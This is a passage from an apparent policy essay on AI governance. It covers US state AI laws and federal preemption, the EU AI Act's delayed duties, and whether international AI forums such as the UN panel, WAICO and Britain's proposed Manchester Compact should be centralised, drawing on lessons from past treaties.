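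Susan Rose-Ackerman, an economist and legal scholar, doubted that states would experiment enough. In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), she pointed out that a state bears the cost of its own failures, while every other state can copy its successes for free. Suppose a trial costs one state $10 million and leads to an improvement worth $3 million to each of the 50 states. The country gains a net $140 million, but the state that ran the trial loses $7 million, so its legislators would rather wait for another state to go first.

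California did go first, perhaps because many leading developers are based there and its legislators could expect national attention. New York's decision to rewrite its law to resemble California's fits Rose-Ackerman's prediction better. Congress could change the incentives by paying states to try different methods and measure them properly. A federal ceiling would end such trials in the areas it covers.

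### Is anyone measuring the results?

There is little evidence so far on whether these state laws work. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law starts a year later. Beginning in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives. The summaries will be useful, but a count of reports can't show whether a law works, because an increase could mean that accidents have become more common or that developers have become more honest.

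Since 2023 New York City has required employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to publish yearly bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked for the audits of 391 employers and found 18. The law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, and outsiders can't tell how many did.

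The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The check by a second level of government found possible violations that the first had missed. But neither the city nor the state measured whether employers now treated applicants more fairly, which another city would need to know before copying the law.

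The value of the states as laboratories is therefore still mostly unproven. Congress would lose little knowledge by displacing the current state frontier laws, because they are similar and have produced few findings. A permanent ceiling on state regulation would lose more, because it would also prevent states from trying new methods.

### What happened in the EU

The EU chose one law because its members wanted to prevent a company from facing 27 different sets of AI rules. The AI Act applies directly in every member state and generally bars a state from adding its own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. For example, a country may give workers more protection from their employers' use of AI and put tighter limits on police use of live face recognition.

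EU countries share the same rules, but most of the enforcers are national. Each country appoints authorities to supervise AI systems on its market, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A national authority that finds a dangerous system can restrict it at home and must notify the others. If nobody objects within a set period, usually three months, the rest have to act too. Unlike Europe's old system for cars, this doesn't rely on a single authority. However, any error in the Act itself applies in all 27 countries.

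The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the standards meant to explain how to comply were late, and many governments had missed the deadline for appointing their authorities. In 2026 the EU delayed the duties by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Part of the Act | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
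|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent | No specific ban | Banned |
| Systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company | Mainly national authorities | Mainly the AI Office |

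The Commission had first proposed starting the high-risk duties once the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty and stop a slow committee from postponing the law indefinitely. The amendments did not delay the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

There were good reasons for the delay. Companies can't easily follow a rule whose details don't exist yet, and a rushed standard might have been worse than a late one. Laws on discrimination and data protection also continued to apply. But job applicants have to wait 16 months even in countries that were ready to enforce the new duties. When Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI in 2025, only people in Colorado had to wait.

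The FRONTIER Act could create a similar gap in the United States. It gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for outside verifiers, and agencies often miss such deadlines. Its section on state law doesn't delay preemption until those rules are written, so states could lose their powers before the federal system is working. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it applies in practice.

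## Should international AI governance have one forum or many?

No shared legislature can settle differences between the United States, the EU and China, so they have to negotiate, and first they have to agree on a forum. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the talks moved to the OECD.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to ask whether AI needs one central body. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization governs most trade, for example, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. Of their six considerations, two favour a central body, two count against it, and two depend on how governments design it.

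### Power and cost

A central body has more influence over governments and other organisations. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules.

The treaties on the ozone layer and the climate show what can happen when nobody has that authority. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The protocol encouraged manufacturers to use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) instead. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases, and a common one traps more than a thousand times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries then promised to limit greenhouse gases, including HFCs. A company could obey both treaties, but they still conflicted, because switching to HFCs under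 the first worked against the goal of the second.

The Kyoto Protocol also undermined the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. Under Kyoto, factories in developing countries could destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant that Montreal was phasing out, and sell the resulting emission credits to companies in rich countries. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant, so factories had a reason to keep making it.

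No organisation could overrule either treaty. The Montreal Protocol's members finally dealt with the main conflict in 2016 by adopting the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs over about three decades. A central body might also have accepted HFCs at first, because the ozone layer needed urgent protection and few substitutes were ready. The slow correction is therefore a stronger argument for centralisation than the initial acceptance of HFCs.

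The WTO has become a less convincing model since then. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear new cases after December 2019. A country that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing. Cihon and colleagues had acknowledged that the WTO's power might only reflect the power of the states behind it.

No AI body has comparable power. The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose not to recommend policies in its first report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

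The second argument for a central body is cost. When hundreds of agreements cover related subjects, governments pay repeatedly for travel, reports and secretariats, and poorer countries and civil society groups may be unable to take part.

AI meetings now put the same strain on small delegations. In the week of 6 July 2026, Geneva hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society. An AI conference in Shanghai began a week later, followed by meetings of Asia-Pacific ministers. A ministry with two AI specialists could not have covered them all.

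The UN dialogue was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, and people and organisations sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. A single forum also reduces travel, but its participants can still disagree about what it should work on. For the UN dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

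### Speed, brittleness and ambition

Cihon and colleagues expected a central body to be slow, especially if it had many members. It took 19 countries eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In a round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut.

The UN's work on AI fits this pattern. Member states promised a scientific panel and a dialogue in September 2024, and the panel published its first report in July 2026. The report estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, their capacity grew roughly eight- to 40-fold while governments set up the panel and the panel wrote its report.

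Smaller groups haven't always been faster. The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and in mid-2026 it still listed only one ratification, the EU's. China was quicker with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed the body in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications (Magliveras, 2026). This helps WAICO start early, but if it had only three members, two could make a decision.

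A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to win over only one institution, its procedures become hard to change, and a public failure can discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues note that separate institutions fail in this way only if all of them fail at once.

That protection depends on the institutions being independent, but AI's forums share people and evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate review backed by about 30 countries. Experts at a July 2026 meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, saw views on AI risk converging across forums, partly because the panel's report and the Safety Report identify similar problems. That agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had led the two reports.

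Separate forums don't prevent capture either, because large companies can afford to attend more of them than small charities can. In summer 2026, AI executives had a working lunch with G7 leaders and joined heads of state on a new commission launched with a UN agency.

The last argument against centralisation is that negotiators often have to choose between *breadth*, meaning how many countries join, and *depth*, meaning how much the agreement demands. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change relied on national pledges and imposed few legal obligations, so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, so the other countries had accepted a weaker agreement without securing lasting American membership.

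AI governance has the same trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Every UN member can join the dialogue, but it binds none of them, while the EU AI Act has heavy penalties but applies in only 27 countries. Cihon and colleagues describe a compromise called *critical mass*, in which the countries that matter most for one problem agree on a narrow set of rules and others can join later.

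### Who gains from choosing the forum

Governments and campaigners go forum shopping too, and two cases show that this can help either the powerful or their opponents.

In the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries wanted looser international rules on patents and other intellectual property. They had a lot of influence in the UN Conference on Trade and Development, so rich countries tried to move the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a more specialised UN body. Rich countries then took it to the trade talks that created the WTO, over developing countries' objections.

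Trade talks let rich countries bargain with access to their markets. A country that wanted better access had to accept the whole package, including minimum standards for patents. The WTO could also authorise trade sanctions against a country that broke the rules. Cihon and colleagues report that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

Developing countries and health campaigners later used the same tactic. They took the issue of patented medicine prices to the World Health Organization and human rights bodies, and in 2001 WTO members declared that the patent rules should not stop countries from protecting public health. The declaration softened the rules but left them in place.

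The campaign against landmines is a better example of forum shopping by people with less power. Governments were discussing mines under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, so a few military powers could block a ban. In 1996 the governments agreed only on tighter restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 countries signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997.

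Campaigners against landmines got a stronger treaty by going ahead without the countries most opposed to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia began to leave because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty could still do good without the major powers because a country that clears its own minefields protects its own people, even if other armies keep using mines.

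Campaigners against autonomous weapons have considered following this example, because talks on those weapons also stalled under the conventional weapons treaty. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for controls on these weapons.

Having more than one AI forum can also help smaller states avoid depending on one power. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chips and AI supply chains, in June 2026 and signed the agreement for China's WAICO in July. It can seek American technology through the first and Chinese help through the second. But Kazakhstan would lose this advantage if the United States or China made help conditional on leaving the other's forum.

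### When overlapping bodies divide the work

Cihon and colleagues could not predict whether separate AI bodies would coordinate or conflict. History has examples of both. Many trade agreements came together in the WTO, but only after decades.

In political science, a *regime complex* is a set of overlapping international institutions on one subject, with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor developed the idea in a 2004 article on the ownership of plant genes. The same seed could count as shared, national or private property under different international agreements. In 1983, members of the UN's food agency declared plant genes the common heritage of mankind. A 1992 convention on biodiversity recognised each country's sovereign rights over its own. In 1994, trade negotiators required countries to protect breeders' rights over new plant varieties.

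Raustiala and Victor found that governments negotiated in each body with the other bodies in mind. Governments sometimes created an inconsistency on purpose, hoping to force a change to a rule they disliked in another body. Better communication between officials won't remove an inconsistency that a government wants.

In 2011 Robert Keohane and Victor used climate agreements to make a more favourable case. When countries' interests differ and nobody knows which policies will work, a loose set of institutions can be easier to adapt than a single treaty. It also lets some countries go ahead without waiting for the rest, as Elinor Ostrom had argued. They proposed judging each regime complex by standards such as coherence, fairness and accountability, and didn't assume that every one works well.

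Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier argued in 2009 that when several rules apply, it is harder to tell what a government has promised and easier for that government to choose the rule it prefers. Governments with many lawyers are best able to exploit this, though weaker groups sometimes find an ally in another forum, as the health campaigners did.

Whether overlapping bodies divide the work depends partly on who belongs to them. Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argued in 2014 that governments that belong to both bodies usually lose when the bodies conflict, so they have a reason to give each a separate task. When the bodies have different members, each group can back its own body and let the dispute continue.

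The ozone and climate treaties support part of this argument, since nearly the same countries belonged to both and eventually resolved the conflict over HFCs. But shared membership wasn't enough, because companies also had to develop substitutes for HFCs and rich countries had to help pay for the switch.

The United States and China both belong to the UN and the G20, a group of major economies. They have fewer of the newer AI bodies in common, so the governments best placed to prevent a conflict between two of those bodies don't belong to both.

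### The forums of late 2026

The UN has the widest membership. Its panel assesses the science and its dialogue brings governments together, but neither can make binding rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel has a three-year term, and the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

All members of the G7 have signed the Council of Europe's convention, which is not yet in force, but China has not.

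The network of national AI institutes connects government bodies that study and test advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, launched it in November 2024 without China. The members compare methods and run joint tests but make no rules for developers.

WAICO, based in Shanghai, will deal only with civilian AI. Its founding agreement covers access to technology, open-source development, governance rules and technical standards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries acceded soon after the first 29 signed, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

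Experts at the July meeting called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" and said it had few African participants. They seem to be wrong about the participants, since Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African founders. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". But WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

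The newest proposal is Britain's Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

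Britain has put an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks are slow, British developers could wait longer for binding rules at home.

The table compares these five forums in pairs. Some entries are predictions, because WAICO is still being set up and nobody has agreed the compact.

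| Pair | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UN and Council of Europe | Overlap | Both cover human rights, but only the convention will create legal duties |
| UN and institutes | Overlap, with different tasks | The panel reviews evidence, and the institutes help produce it |
| UN and WAICO | Overlap | Both want wider access to AI; WAICO's agreement promises convergence with the UN process |
| UN and Manchester Compact | Overlap | Both cover safety and human oversight, but the compact would have fewer members |
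| Council of Europe and institutes | Little overlap | One sets duties for states, and the other studies how to test models |
| Council of Europe and WAICO | Divergence | One starts from rights and democracy, the other from development, but a country could join both |
| Council of Europe and Manchester Compact | Overlap | Both cover oversight and risk |
| Institutes and WAICO | Possible divergence | Each could develop its own technical methods, with few members in common |
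| Institutes and Manchester Compact | Overlap | Britain's institute belongs to the network and is drafting the compact's standards |
| WAICO and Manchester Compact | Possible conflict | Open release of a dangerous model would put it in the hands of people the compact aims to exclude |

The possible conflict in the last row resembles the one over HFCs. WAICO's members want to encourage open-source AI, which lets poorer countries run and adapt models without depending on a foreign company. For most models, this doesn't harm the compact's aims. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so more open access to a model that can help someone make a weapon also makes misuse easier. Both groups could avoid the conflict by exempting the most dangerous models from the promise of openness.

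Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring whether the overlapping international forums that govern AI contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether they organise themselves to fill gaps. Clear contradictions are rare so far, partly because most of the forums make no binding rules. There is some coordination, including an effort by rich democracies to encourage use of an existing OECD classification of AI incidents. The forums do worst at filling gaps, because none of the five has a system for checking whether a state is secretly developing dangerous AI.

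### Accepting fragmentation or warning against it

Some recent authors think the search for global rules is a distraction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that the decisions that matter most will come from the hospitals, banks and city governments that adopt AI. This is reasonable for adoption, since a hospital in Kenya and a bank in Germany need different rules, but it applies less to a model that people can copy across borders.

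Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) offer evidence in *Pragmatic pluralism* that countries can agree on problems without agreeing on laws. They analysed 327 policy documents from the G20, the African Union, ASEAN and APEC. A language model first sorted the material by theme, and the researchers then checked the quotations by hand.

All four groups prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work and gender equality, but chose different tools. APEC favours supervised trials of new systems to reduce bias in AI, while ASEAN relies on fairness safeguards and the African Union wants data that represents African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this *functional equivalence*, meaning that different rules can achieve similar results.

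The governments' documents show similar aims, but they can't show that the tools worked equally well. A supervised trial might reveal a bias that better data would have left in place, or better data might remove one that a trial would have missed. To test functional equivalence, researchers would have to measure how often similar people in different countries got unfair decisions.

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a companion study from the same project, examined 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO. It recommends cooperating in one field at a time instead of seeking a comprehensive agreement on principles. This resembles the critical-mass approach and has the advantage that a dispute over military AI need not stop doctors from agreeing on medical AI.

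The opposite worry is *arbitrage*, in which developers move work to the country with the weakest rules. If one country requires demanding tests and another doesn't, developers who avoid the tests gain a competitive advantage. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, says he thinks a single global regulator is unlikely. He wants countries to recognise each other's certificates, based on shared standards and records of how developers trained and tested each model.

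Marwala's essay doesn't document any developer making such a move, and the most advanced developers can't relocate easily. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A company that left both countries would have to find its computing power in the remaining 10% or so. Moving also wouldn't exempt it from rules tied to sales, since a developer that sells a model in the EU has to obey the AI Act wherever it is based.

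Regulatory arbitrage is easier with a finished model, because a small team could modify a published one in a country with no relevant rules and offer it online to everyone. Mutual recognition of certificates wouldn't stop that team, which would have no reason to seek one. Mutual recognition could also spread one authority's mistake to every country that accepted its certificates, as happened with Europe's diesel cars. A shared standard could mislead many regulators at once, as the Basel risk weights did.

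### What fails if a major state stays outside

The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three kinds of problem: those one country can solve alone, those that need effort from many countries, and those where the result can be spoiled if even one country fails to take part. Any capable country could invent a vaccine, for example, but smallpox was eradicated only once every country had eliminated it. AI governance includes all three kinds.

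| Function | Who has to take part | Without the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a better safety test | One capable country that publishes it | Works |
| Accepting each other's test results | Any two willing countries | Works among members |
| Learning from incidents | As many countries as possible | Works less well |
| Stopping a dangerous model from spreading online | Every country where someone could publish it | Fails |
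| Verifying a limit on dangerous development | Every country able to break the limit | Fails |

Verification is the hardest of these. Suppose countries agree to ban AI systems from designing their successors without human supervision, a danger that Burnham calls a "tipping point". Each country would have to declare its large data centres and let inspectors examine the chips and the records of what ran on them. Inspectors would also need satellite images, electricity data or other ways to find undeclared sites. Even then, they might struggle to tell forbidden research from ordinary use of the same chips.

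If China stayed out of an agreement to limit AI, inspectors could in principle still reach about 85% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, but no more than about 25% if the United States stayed out. Even China's smaller share might be enough to build a dangerous system, though perhaps a little later, so inspecting most of the computing power wouldn't make the limit safe.

Members of a treaty may also become less committed to it if a rival stays outside. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and inspect each other's sites. The United States withdrew in 2019, mainly over what it said was Russian cheating, but American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was building such missiles freely. A limit on AI would face the same complaint from the start if either leading country stayed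 outside.

The missile treaty also shows that verification doesn't need a global organisation, because two governments ran the inspections themselves. A limit on AI needs the participation of the few countries with enough chips and expertise to break it, and a forum of 190 other countries can't make up for their absence.

The G20 is a more promising place for such talks than WAICO or the institutes' network because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors. The compact's independent experts would check developers, which is easier than having rival governments check each other. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico article, describes the obstacles as American reservations,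 Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

Smaller agreements might come first. The experts at the July meeting doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China worked together on specific issues, such as how to respond when something goes wrong with a model that anyone can download. Each country could warn the other about such a model without opening its data centres to inspectors.
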